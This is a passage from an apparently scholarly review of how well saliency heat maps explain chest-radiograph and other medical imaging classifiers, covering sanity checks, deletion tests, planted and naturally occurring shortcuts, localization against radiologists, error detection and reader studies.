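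They also compared the results with a test that covers up the regions a map ranks highest and measures how much the network's output falls. On that test, Guided Backpropagation clearly did better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, reversing their order under randomization. By contrast, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights, which fits the original verdict on Guided Backpropagation. But it also found that results depend on how the weights are randomized.

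An unchanged map is still a reason to suspect the method, but before rejecting it, one has to check that the network's response to that part of the image changed.

### Eight methods on chest radiographs

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, brought the randomization test to radiology and added three other tests. They used 10,675 radiographs from a public pneumothorax collection, with outlines marking the trapped air, and 14,863 from a pneumonia collection, with boxes marking the affected areas. Their main networks performed well, with an AUROC of 0.889 for pneumothorax and 0.936 for pneumonia.

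They tested eight methods. Six were the gradient map, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The others were a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients and XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but ranks whole regions instead of single pixels. The four criteria were:

- **Localization:** Does the map pick out the marked area?
- **Sensitivity to weights:** Once all the weights are random, does the map differ from the original as much as maps of two different radiographs usually differ from each other?
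- **Repeatability:** Do two separately trained networks of the same design produce similar maps, with an SSIM above 0.5?
- **Reproducibility:** Do two networks of different designs produce similar maps, by the same standard?

The localization test treated the heat at each pixel as a prediction that the pixel lies inside the marked area. Precision is the share of hot pixels that are inside the marked area, and recall is the share of the marked area that is hot. The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold for "hot" changes, and a perfect map would get 1.

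They also scored two alternatives to heat maps, a network trained specifically to find the area and an "average mask" made by averaging all the marked areas in the training and validation images. The mask is the same for every patient, so it shows only where the disease usually is.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
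| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to localize | 0.404 | 0.596 |

On the pneumonia images, XRAI was the only method that located the disease better than the average mask, which is the same for every patient. The other seven methods did worse than the mask. SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients even located pneumonia better when the network had random weights than when it had trained ones.

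The next table shows the collection on which each method passed each test. For localization, passing means beating the average mask.

| Method | Localization | Sensitivity to weights | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated Gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
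| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Guided Backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |

No method passed all four tests on either collection. XRAI was the best at localization and the most repeatable, but it failed the sensitivity test on both collections. A map that did not depend on the network at all would be perfectly repeatable, and the average mask would score perfectly on both repeatability and reproducibility. Those two criteria therefore partly reward the independence from the network that the sensitivity test penalizes. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that two networks need not have the same explanation, since they may have learned to use different evidence.

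Some results were also very close to the limit for passing. On the pneumothorax images, Grad-CAM passed the sensitivity test with an SSIM of 0.430, just under its limit of 0.435, and Guided Backpropagation passed with 0.355 against a limit of 0.359. The gradient failed with 0.250, just over its limit of 0.239. These differences are much smaller than the variation in the scores, so all three results could easily have been reversed.

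Test results also depend on how the maps are compared. In a shorter paper on the pneumonia collection, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), the same group compared maps by rank correlation and by overlap with the boxes. The gradient and smoothed Integrated Gradients maps barely responded to random weights or changed labels, although both methods pass the sensitivity test for pneumonia in the table above. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, ran similar tests on AI for bone and joint images. XRAI was among five methods that passed their sensitivity test, but again no method met all four criteria.

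Only Grad-CAM passed the sensitivity test in all of these studies, which is fairly good evidence that its maps depend on what the network has learned.

The localization results are harder to interpret because they measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax and which may lie mostly outside the marked area. If a network relied on the tube, a faithful map would highlight it and score poorly. The low scores do show that nobody should use these maps to find the edge of a pneumothorax, and Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to localize instead.

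### Radiographs altered to separate the map from the prediction

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, changed the radiographs rather than the networks. They trained two networks to recognize five findings in chest X-rays from Stanford and tested seven heat map methods on 202 images. They altered these images with the technique used in adversarial attacks, in which a program searches for a tiny change to the pixels that has a chosen effect on the network.

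In the first experiment, the program searched for changes that would reverse the prediction but preserve the map. For one patient, the predicted probability of atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) fell from 67.1% to 2%, while the maps stayed much the same. Across the test set, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, so the networks ranked the patients almost exactly backward. The new maps were still similar to the originals, with an average SSIM of 0.76 to 0.88.

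In the second experiment, the program instead kept the predictions the same and tried to move the heat to a square in the top right corner of the image. The AUROC stayed at 0.88, but every method's maps resembled the square more than they resembled the original maps.

Grad-CAM's method helps explain how a map can look the same after such a large drop in probability. When the probability falls from 67.1% to 2%, the class score falls from about 0.7 to −3.9. Grad-CAM drops negative values, so the map's total does not track this score. Display software then usually rescales the remaining values to make the hottest patch red whatever its value, so the picture shows where the remaining support for the finding lies but not how much there is.

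An unchanged map may also be correct. The same patch of lung could be decisive whether or not the network finds atelectasis, and a map of influence might then look the same in both cases. The result of the second experiment is harder to defend. The heat in the corner may be calculated correctly for the altered image, but a doctor would learn nothing useful from it about a prediction that had not changed.

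Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial prototype without access to its design or weights. They altered radiographs to mislead three networks of their own, then gave the altered images to the prototype. Its average AUROC on four findings fell by 8.6%, but its maps barely changed, with an SSIM above 0.88. A doctor relying on the maps would have had no warning that the predictions were less accurate.

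Zhang and colleagues showed two radiologists 270 pairs of images and asked which image in each pair had been altered. The more experienced radiologist was right 121 times and the other 63 times, while guessing would give about 135 correct answers. The team concludes that the changes are hard to see, which fits the more experienced radiologist's score. The other score is too far below 135 to be explained by chance if that radiologist chose an image every time. That radiologist may have noticed a difference but mistaken the original for the altered image.

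These experiments prove that a prediction can change without a matching change in its map, or the reverse, with no visible sign. They do not show how often this happens in a hospital, because a program searched for alterations that would cause it. Zhang and colleagues report a low correlation between changes in predictions and changes in maps (0.26 at most), but for the same reason this is not an estimate for ordinary radiographs.

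### Deleting what the map marks

Researchers can also test a map on ordinary images with a deletion test. A program removes patches from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so a low average confidence is a good result.

Suppose an image has four patches and the network uses only the first. Its confidence is 0.9 with that patch and 0.1 without it. A program removes the patches one at a time, starting with the one the heat map ranks highest, and records the confidence at the start and after each removal. A faithful map ranks the first patch highest, so the recorded values are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.26. A map that ranks this patch last gives an average of 0.74.

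Now suppose the program replaces patches with black squares, and the network's training images contained none. Any black square might lower the network's confidence to 0.1 just because it is unfamiliar. Both maps would then score 0.26, and the test would no longer distinguish the good map from the bad one.

Something very similar happened in a breast MRI study, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026). The study used a vision transformer that classified scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It removed patches from the scans in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed value: black, white, or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the network's calculations, so nothing had to replace it. The table shows the deletion scores for three of the study's heat-map methods and for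 a random order.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

All three methods are clearly better than a random order with attention masking, but look no better than random with black patches. The black value was outside the range of values in the test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think the network was probably reacting to how unusual the images were. Someone who had used only black patches might have concluded that none of these maps was faithful.

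The top two methods also changed places depending on the replacement and on whether the score covered the whole test or just the first 30% of removals. Their confidence intervals overlap, so this may be chance. Another method, GMAR, scores 0.412 in one of the paper's tables and 0.445 in another for what appears to be the same test, so small differences in such rankings are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

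Comparing Grad-CAM with attention maps can also be unfair because Grad-CAM explains one class, such as "malignant", whereas some attention maps are the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore seems to come from targeting a single class.

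Attention masking is available only for transformers. The 121-layer network common in chest X-ray research needs a value for every pixel, so a tester has to choose values for the masked ones. Binder and colleagues used a blurred copy of the image, which looks less strange than a black square, but a blurred lung may resemble disease. Even attention masking gives the transformer an incomplete image, which it may not have learned to handle.

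Each test has its own weakness, so it helps to combine several. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) combined three to study medical vision-language models, which take both images and text. It checked whether a map overlapped the marked area more than misplaced boxes did, how closely the map matched radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the hot patches changed the model's output. Every vision-language model failed at least one test, but the ordinary chest X-ray classifiers used for comparison passed all three. Maps of these classifiers can therefore carry information about location and influence, even though such maps did poorly against the average mask.

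### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Researchers can check a heat map against a known answer if they decide in advance what the network will rely on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. The task for the hand images was to judge bone age. They pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto every training image from a child before puberty, so that a network could learn to use the tag instead of the bones. Other versions used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

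To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they pasted the tag onto images that it had placed in other age groups. If the network then moved more than 85% of these images to the pre-puberty group, they counted it as relying on the tag. They also trained normal networks, which moved fewer than 10%.

For a network that relies on the tag, an ideal map of a tagged image would highlight only the tag. On the hand images, the gradient map had an average SSIM of 0.65 with this ideal, and Guided Backpropagation had 0.81. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network ignored it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. For normal networks, the gradient map still had an SSIM of 0.56 with the same ideal. On the dog photographs, it matched the ideal better for the normal networks (0.76) than for those that relied on the tag (0.71).

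The blur was even harder to detect, and none of the maps reliably revealed it. This is unsurprising because a heat map can mark a location but cannot show that the background there is too smooth.

Even a perfect result would not have shown that the network used relevant evidence. Suppose its map highlights only the tag, changes completely when the weights are random, and correctly predicts that covering the tag will change the output. This map passes every test of faithfulness, yet the network is still estimating a child's age from a hospital's initials. The tests show that the map depends on the model. Recognizing that the tag is bad evidence requires knowing that it has nothing to do with bone age, and Adebayo and colleagues say that this takes expertise in the subject.

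An engineer may not suspect the tag and may look only at images without one. Maps of those images cannot highlight the tag, so the only possible warning would be something else unusual in the map. The team therefore compared maps of untagged images from the two kinds of network and concluded that they gave no useful warning. Their figures are less clear-cut. The maps did differ, with an SSIM of only 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except Guided Backpropagation. But an engineer would not have a normal network to compare with. A difference would not prove much either, because separately trained networks often produced dissimilar maps in Arun and colleagues' repeatability test, which had no planted shortcut.

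The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who did not know about possible shortcuts gave the defective classifier a median of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps may have made them a little more cautious, but the median did not fall below the middle of the scale.

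Telling people about the possible shortcuts did not help those with SmoothGrad maps, whose median was still 3. Only the group with results from TCAV rejected the defective classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named, such as "tag", so the user has to suspect the right concept beforehand.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on this task. A good score would show that the explanation contains a trace of the shortcut, but a person would still have to notice the trace and understand what it meant.

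Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a network uses a visible shortcut, such as a tag, to compute maps for images that contain it and for the class it is supposed to indicate. Anyone with that suspicion can also test the network directly, as the team did, by pasting the tag onto other images. Unlike the maps, this test does not give a false alarm when the network ignores the tag.

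## Evidence from hospital images: shortcuts, localization and errors

Hospital radiographs contain shortcuts that nobody planted, and heat maps have helped researchers find some of them. This is the best practical evidence in favour of the maps, but it comes from audits, in which researchers study a network across many images and test their suspicions with experiments. A doctor looking at a single flagged image and its map cannot do that, so it also matters how well maps locate disease and whether they give any sign that a flag is wrong.

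### Metal tokens in the corner of the film

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 frontal radiographs from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital system in Indiana. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then measured their AUROC on new patients.

| Training images | New patients, same source | Patients elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
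| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

Every network did worse on images from hospitals it wasn't trained on. The two networks trained on a single source did only slightly worse on the Indiana data, and that could be due to chance, because the data included only 39 images with pneumonia.

The 0.931 is misleading because, on the pooled images, the network could also exploit the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals by recognizing which one an image came from. When the researchers tested it on each hospital's images separately, it scored 0.733 at the NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, about the same as the networks trained on one source.

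The team tested how easily a network could learn to recognize the hospital an image came from. The trained network got only 12 of 22,062 NIH images and 2 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images wrong. Class activation maps for the NIH images were especially hot in the corners, and on some images they highlighted a metal token that technicians put there to mark the patient's left or right side. The maps were useful here because someone reading the film for pneumonia would have little reason to study the token.

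These maps came from the network that identified hospitals, not from the pneumonia networks. They showed that a network could identify the hospital from the token, but not that a pneumonia network had used this information. To test that, the team assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5%. The network relied more on which hospital a patient came from when this better predicted pneumonia. With equal rates, its AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its AUROC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

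The heat maps that highlighted the token also made the problem look smaller than it was. The maps divided each image into 49 squares, and on average the model could identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 of them. So many squares contributed that the researchers had to subtract the map's average before the token stood out. Cropping out the tokens would have left many other clues to the source.

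The researchers found another shortcut without using a heat map. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's portable images taken in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no mistakes in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common in the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so knowing the department could also help a network guess the label. The researchers worked out how the network could separate the images only when they looked through them themselves. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had an inverted colour scheme, with air in white, and distinctive text.

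### Markers, borders and shoulders in COVID-19 images

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data to see what they had learned. The positive images came from a collection of 408 radiographs, mostly cropped from figures in scientific publications, and the negative images came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections, medical or not, would therefore separate patients with COVID-19 from those without it.

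The networks lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain. The team also trained networks on the Spanish images, where the positive and negative cases came from more similar sources. These networks also had high accuracy on images from the same source and low accuracy on images from elsewhere.

The team also considered less worrying explanations for the gap. It did not shrink when they tried simpler networks, which might have been less prone to learning shortcuts. They also checked whether the Spanish cases were harder, since a patient can test positive and still have a normal-looking radiograph. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

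The heat maps gave more specific clues. DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baseline images, in this case radiographs of patients without COVID-19. Some of the heat fell on the lungs, but a lot of it fell on the left and right markers, on arrows drawn on the published images, and on the edges of the film. In one positive radiograph, the hottest areas were the bottom corners.

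The team then used a generative adversarial network, a system that learns to produce convincing images, to redraw negative radiographs to look positive and positive ones to look negative. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. Unlike a heat map, the redrawn radiograph shows what changed as well as where.

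Finally, they edited images by hand. In one pair of radiographs, they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image:

- The negative image's odds of COVID-19, according to the network, rose about a millionfold.
- The positive image's odds fell by a factor of about 280.

In another negative image, they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive collection. This raised the odds by a factor of about 700. For each edit, they also made 1,000 comparison edits with random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect. These are single examples, but they show directly that the network responded to a marker or to the position of the shoulders. The map alone could not have shown this, because a map can highlight a tag that the network ignores.

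The study also weakens the common advice to trust a network if it does well at another hospital. Networks could still recognize a patient's sex at new hospitals, and whether the X-ray beam had passed through the chest from the front or the back. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that recognizes men will look accurate at both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

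They recommend explanation tools as a prerequisite for clinical use. Their results support this recommendation for developers auditing a network, who can follow up a suspicious map with an experiment. They did not test whether a map helps diagnose an individual patient.

The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. The Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington, warned that such shortcuts could lead to diagnostic errors in clinics. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), a systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models for reading COVID-19 images, and shortcuts were a major reason.

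### Signals that have no location

A heat map can point to a metal token because the token is in one place, but it has no particular spot to mark when a network relies on a shortcut spread over the whole image, such as sharpness. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one type of shortcut in a dataset. In COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 radiographs, these networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. They detected no such differences in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

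*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race, which the paper treats as a social category rather than a biological one. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including images from hospitals that had supplied no training data, although radiologists generally believe that nobody can see race on a radiograph.

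The team tried to find out how the networks did this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and the patients' recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Limiting the brightness of the image, which removes most of the information about bone density, hardly affected the networks' performance. They also did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

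An earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, gives details about location. The researchers divided each chest radiograph into a grid of three by three squares. When they blacked out one square and trained a network on the rest, the AUROC was 0.90 or 0.91 no matter which square was missing. They also trained networks on a single square, enlarged to full size:

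| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Most of the squares contain enough information on their own, and none is essential.

Five radiologists examined Grad-CAM maps of the race-prediction networks, and the team called the maps "non-contributory" because no region consistently stood out. Covering the highlighted areas with blank rectangles lowered the AUROC, but not below 0.67. The drop suggests that those areas mattered, though the rectangles themselves may have disrupted the networks.

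Even a faithful map would be of little help here. If each of the nine squares adds between 0.98 and 1.02 to the score, for a total of 9, the correct map is almost flat. But if the display software spreads its full colour range between the lowest and highest values, one square will be bright red and another deep blue. Covering the red square would only reduce the score from 9 to about 8, but a reader might conclude from the colours that the network relied on it.

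Stretching the colours less would fix the display, but it would not show what the network had detected in those squares. In a network that diagnoses disease, a signal related to race could come from the same patch of lung as an opacity. The patch would be red whichever signal the network used, and a radiologist would probably find the map reassuring.

Banerjee and colleagues also found information about race in a network trained to detect disease. They replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to predict race, which it did with an AUROC of 0.86 for Black patients. This shows that the network's internal values contain information about race, but not that its diagnoses depend on it. Gichoya and colleagues point to earlier research in which chest X-ray networks would have wrongly labeled more Black and female patients as healthy. They suspect a connection, but their own study did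 not measure such disparities. They recommend comparing a model's performance across racial groups, which requires records of patients' race but not heat maps.

It is also unclear how far the finding extends beyond the kinds of images tested. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports on ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks could predict age and sex from the videos at more than one institution, but they predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not transfer well. The experiments suggested that the networks had predicted race from other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

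### Heat maps compared with radiologists

Most findings on a chest radiograph have a location, and a doctor may use the map to find it. Arun and colleagues had shown that most maps located pneumonia worse than an average mask did, but they had not compared the maps with people. In October 2022, Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* described a study that made that comparison, led by Adriel Saporta, Matthew Lungren and Pranav Rajpurkar, CheXNet's first author.

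The team used 668 radiographs from 500 patients at Stanford. Two experienced radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, from an enlarged heart to medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their results served as the human benchmark.

The researchers tested seven heat map methods. The best combination of method and network was Grad-CAM with the 121-layer network that CheXNet used. They averaged the maps from several saved versions of the network, which generally improved them, and compared the averaged maps with the benchmark in two ways.

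**Overlap** is the area two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. If a radiologist's outline and the hot part of a map each contain 100 pixels and have 50 in common, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. **Hit rate**, a less strict measure, is the share of maps whose hottest pixel falls inside the radiologist's outline.

| Grad-CAM compared with the radiologists | Overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
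| Average over ten findings | 24.0% lower | 29.4% lower |
| Lung lesion, the largest gap | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |
| Findings where Grad-CAM was clearly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings where Grad-CAM was clearly better | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference outlines was higher than the radiologists' for atelectasis and consolidation, and more than twice as high for consolidation. This probably reflects the measure more than the quality of the maps, because radiologists often disagree about where a hazy area ends. Even for an enlarged heart, where they agreed best, their average overlap was only 0.720. The hit rate avoids most of this problem, and by that measure Grad-CAM did not beat the radiologists on any of the ten findings.

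The maps did worst on small findings and on those with long or irregular shapes. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM produced a grid of 14 by 14 values, which software then enlarged to about 2,000 pixels on each side. Each value covered a square more than 140 pixels wide, so a small nodule could easily fit inside one.

An accurate network did not necessarily have accurate maps. For medical devices, the AUROC was 0.969, but the hottest pixel was on the device in only 35.5% of cases. The maps tended to be better when the network was more confident, but the correlation between confidence and overlap was weak (0.285).

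The team was cautious about explaining the poor results. A map may miss the disease because the method misrepresents the network, or because the network relies on something else, in which case the map is accurate. In the team's view, the worst outcome would be to reject a good network because of a bad map.

The researchers also measured localization without penalizing the maps for the network's classification mistakes. This makes the comparison with radiologists fairer, but it leaves out the cases where a doctor most needs a warning, when the network flags a finding that the patient does not have.

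### Looking for wrong flags at a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues tested this directly in November 2026. They asked whether a map could help to pick out wrong flags at a hospital where nobody yet knew the right answers. They trained the 121-layer network and a vision transformer on NIH images, then tested both on 25,554 radiographs:

- 21,834 from new patients at the NIH, with labels extracted from written reports
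- 720 from Stanford, with labels agreed by three or five radiologists
- 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi, with labels agreed by five radiologists

Each combination of a radiograph and a possible finding counted as one decision. Each network made 303,768 decisions, with twelve possible findings per radiograph from the NIH and Hanoi and eight per radiograph from Stanford.

The first test measured localization on 520 findings from the Stanford benchmark. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of the findings with the 121-layer network and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. The results varied widely by disease. With the 121-layer network, the hit rate was 96.4% for an enlarged heart in images from the NIH and 5.3% for thickening of the membrane around the lungs in images from Hanoi.

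To use a map as a warning, a hospital needs a measure that works without a radiologist's outline. Chapagai and colleagues used "anatomical enrichment":

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the map's heat inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the chest region covers}}$$

Software found the lungs and heart on each radiograph and drew a slightly enlarged boundary around them. Enrichment is the fraction of the map's heat inside this boundary divided by the fraction of the image inside it. If the region covers half the image and contains 80% of the heat, enrichment is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. A uniform map scores 1, and a map with most of its heat on a corner marker scores less than 1. The division adjusts for some hospitals framing the chest more tightly than others.

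The other measure was the network's confidence, meaning how far its score was from the threshold for a flag. The researchers compared the two measures by AUROC, which here shows how well each one ranked correct flags above wrong ones.

They then built an error detector from the network's confidence and how much its output changed when they flipped the image left to right. They fitted it on half the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment, and tested it on the other half and at the other hospitals. The last column shows how much enrichment changed the detector's performance.

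| Network and hospital | Confidence alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121-layer, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| 121-layer, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| 121-layer, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

No gain exceeded 0.011, even at the upper end of its confidence interval. Enrichment alone was clearly informative only for the 121-layer network in Hanoi, where it made the combined detector worse.

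This happened because the relation between enrichment and correctness had reversed. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more heat on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to treat enrichment as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with more heat on the chest were more likely to be right. When the researchers refitted the detector with labels from Hanoi, it treated enrichment as a sign that a flag was right, but the improvement was only 0.009 and could have been due to chance.

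Although the effect reversed between the two hospitals, it was tiny at the NIH, where enrichment alone was barely distinguishable from guessing. But LIME and SHAP maps changed in a similar way between the hospitals, so the shift was not specific to Grad-CAM.

Much of this difference probably came from a different mix of findings. At the NIH, the typical enrichment was 1.94 for flags of an enlarged heart and 1.44 for flags of infiltration, a vague term for hazy areas in the lung. If a hospital's heart flags are mostly right and its infiltration flags mostly wrong, high enrichment will go with correct flags overall, even if it is useless for telling a right heart flag from a wrong one. At a hospital with the opposite pattern of errors, high enrichment will go with wrong flags. In the study, the typical result for a single finding was close to 0.5 at both the NIH and Hanoi.

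A hospital may care less about these statistics than about how many false alarms its doctors see. The 121-layer network produced 1,160 flags in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues compared keeping the half with the highest confidence with keeping the half with the highest enrichment:

| Flags kept | False flags | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,160 | 656 | 56.6% |
| 580 with the highest confidence | about 244 | 42.1% |
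| 580 with the highest enrichment | about 292 | 50.3% |

Confidence was clearly a better guide than enrichment, and it doesn't require a heat map. At the NIH, 64.8% of the flags chosen by enrichment were false, compared with 63.6% of all flags. Even with selection by confidence, more than two in five of the remaining flags in Hanoi were false, and discarding the less confident half would also have removed about a third of the correct ones.

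Maps were a little more useful for findings the network had missed. With the 121-layer network, heat tended to be more concentrated on the chest when a finding was missed than when it was truly absent. The network had detected something, but too weakly to reach the threshold. The network's confidence already provided most of this information. After refitting with local labels, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and outside hospital. Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital should use those labels to adjust its thresholds instead, since both networks missed almost all cases of edema at Stanford with the thresholds set at the NIH.

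### Why a false flag can have a plausible map

The heat maps for the 121-layer network's wrong flags usually looked as sensible as those for its correct flags. Typical enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both at all three sites, and fewer than 3% of flags had enrichment below 1. The maps depended on what the network had learned, because they changed completely when the researchers randomized its last layer.

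A plausible map should be expected even when the flag is false, because the network flags a radiograph when it detects strong evidence for the disease, and the class activation map shows where that evidence was. If a patient has an old scar that looks like pneumonia, the scar raises the score and turns red on the map, just as pneumonia would. A radiologist who mistook the scar for pneumonia would point to the same place. The map correctly shows that the network responded to an area in the lung, even though the flag is wrong.

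Heat on a metal token or elsewhere outside the chest could still reveal an error, but few of the images flagged by the 121-layer network had such maps. A shortcut inside the chest, such as a tube, would also produce high enrichment.

Errors in the NIH labels would make the maps of right and wrong flags look more alike than they should. But those errors cannot explain why enrichment did not improve the error detector at Stanford and in Hanoi, where radiologists had agreed on the labels. Some findings were rare at Stanford, with only 10 lesions and 16 cases of pneumothorax, so the results for individual diseases there are imprecise.

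A more serious limitation is that enrichment is a crude summary of a map. It measures how much of the heat is on the chest, but counts a red patch over a rib the same as one over an opacity. Other measures might do better, and Chapagai and colleagues suggest looking at how much maps from different methods differ for the same flag. A radiologist can also see things that enrichment ignores, such as a red patch on healthy lung. No radiologists took part in this test of error detection, so it doesn't show whether they would catch more of the network's mistakes with a map than without one.

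## Experiments with clinicians who see explanations

A doctor can reach the wrong diagnosis even with a heat map that correctly shows what influenced a network. Researchers use reader studies to learn what doctors conclude from explanations. In these experiments, clinicians diagnose cases with different kinds of AI advice, and researchers compare their answers with a reference diagnosis.

### Measuring reliance

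Most reader studies report diagnostic accuracy, the share of cases a clinician gets right. This can be a poor guide to whether an explanation improved the clinician's judgement. For example, an explanation could make a doctor who answers a yes-or-no question about 100 radiographs 10 percentage points more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
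|---|---|---|
| Correct advice the doctor follows | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice the doctor follows | 40% | 50% |
| Correct answers if the AI is right on 80 radiographs | 76 | 82 |
| Correct answers if the AI is right on 40 radiographs | 68 | 66 |

If an explanation makes a doctor follow an AI's advice more often, but no better at telling right advice from wrong, the doctor's accuracy rises with a good AI and falls with a poor one. Measuring reliance on correct advice and reliance on wrong advice separately is therefore more informative. An explanation improves judgement if it widens the gap between the two.

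Many studies also record how long each case takes and ask clinicians how much they trust the AI. Fewer test whether clinicians can predict the AI's output. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) asked radiologists to guess, on a rating scale, whether the AI had found a pneumothorax. When it had, radiologists who saw explanations tended to give higher ratings, even when they thought the patient was very unlikely to have one. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Being able to predict the AI's answer also doesn't mean a clinician knows whether that answer is right.

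### A model that diagnosed pneumonia from age

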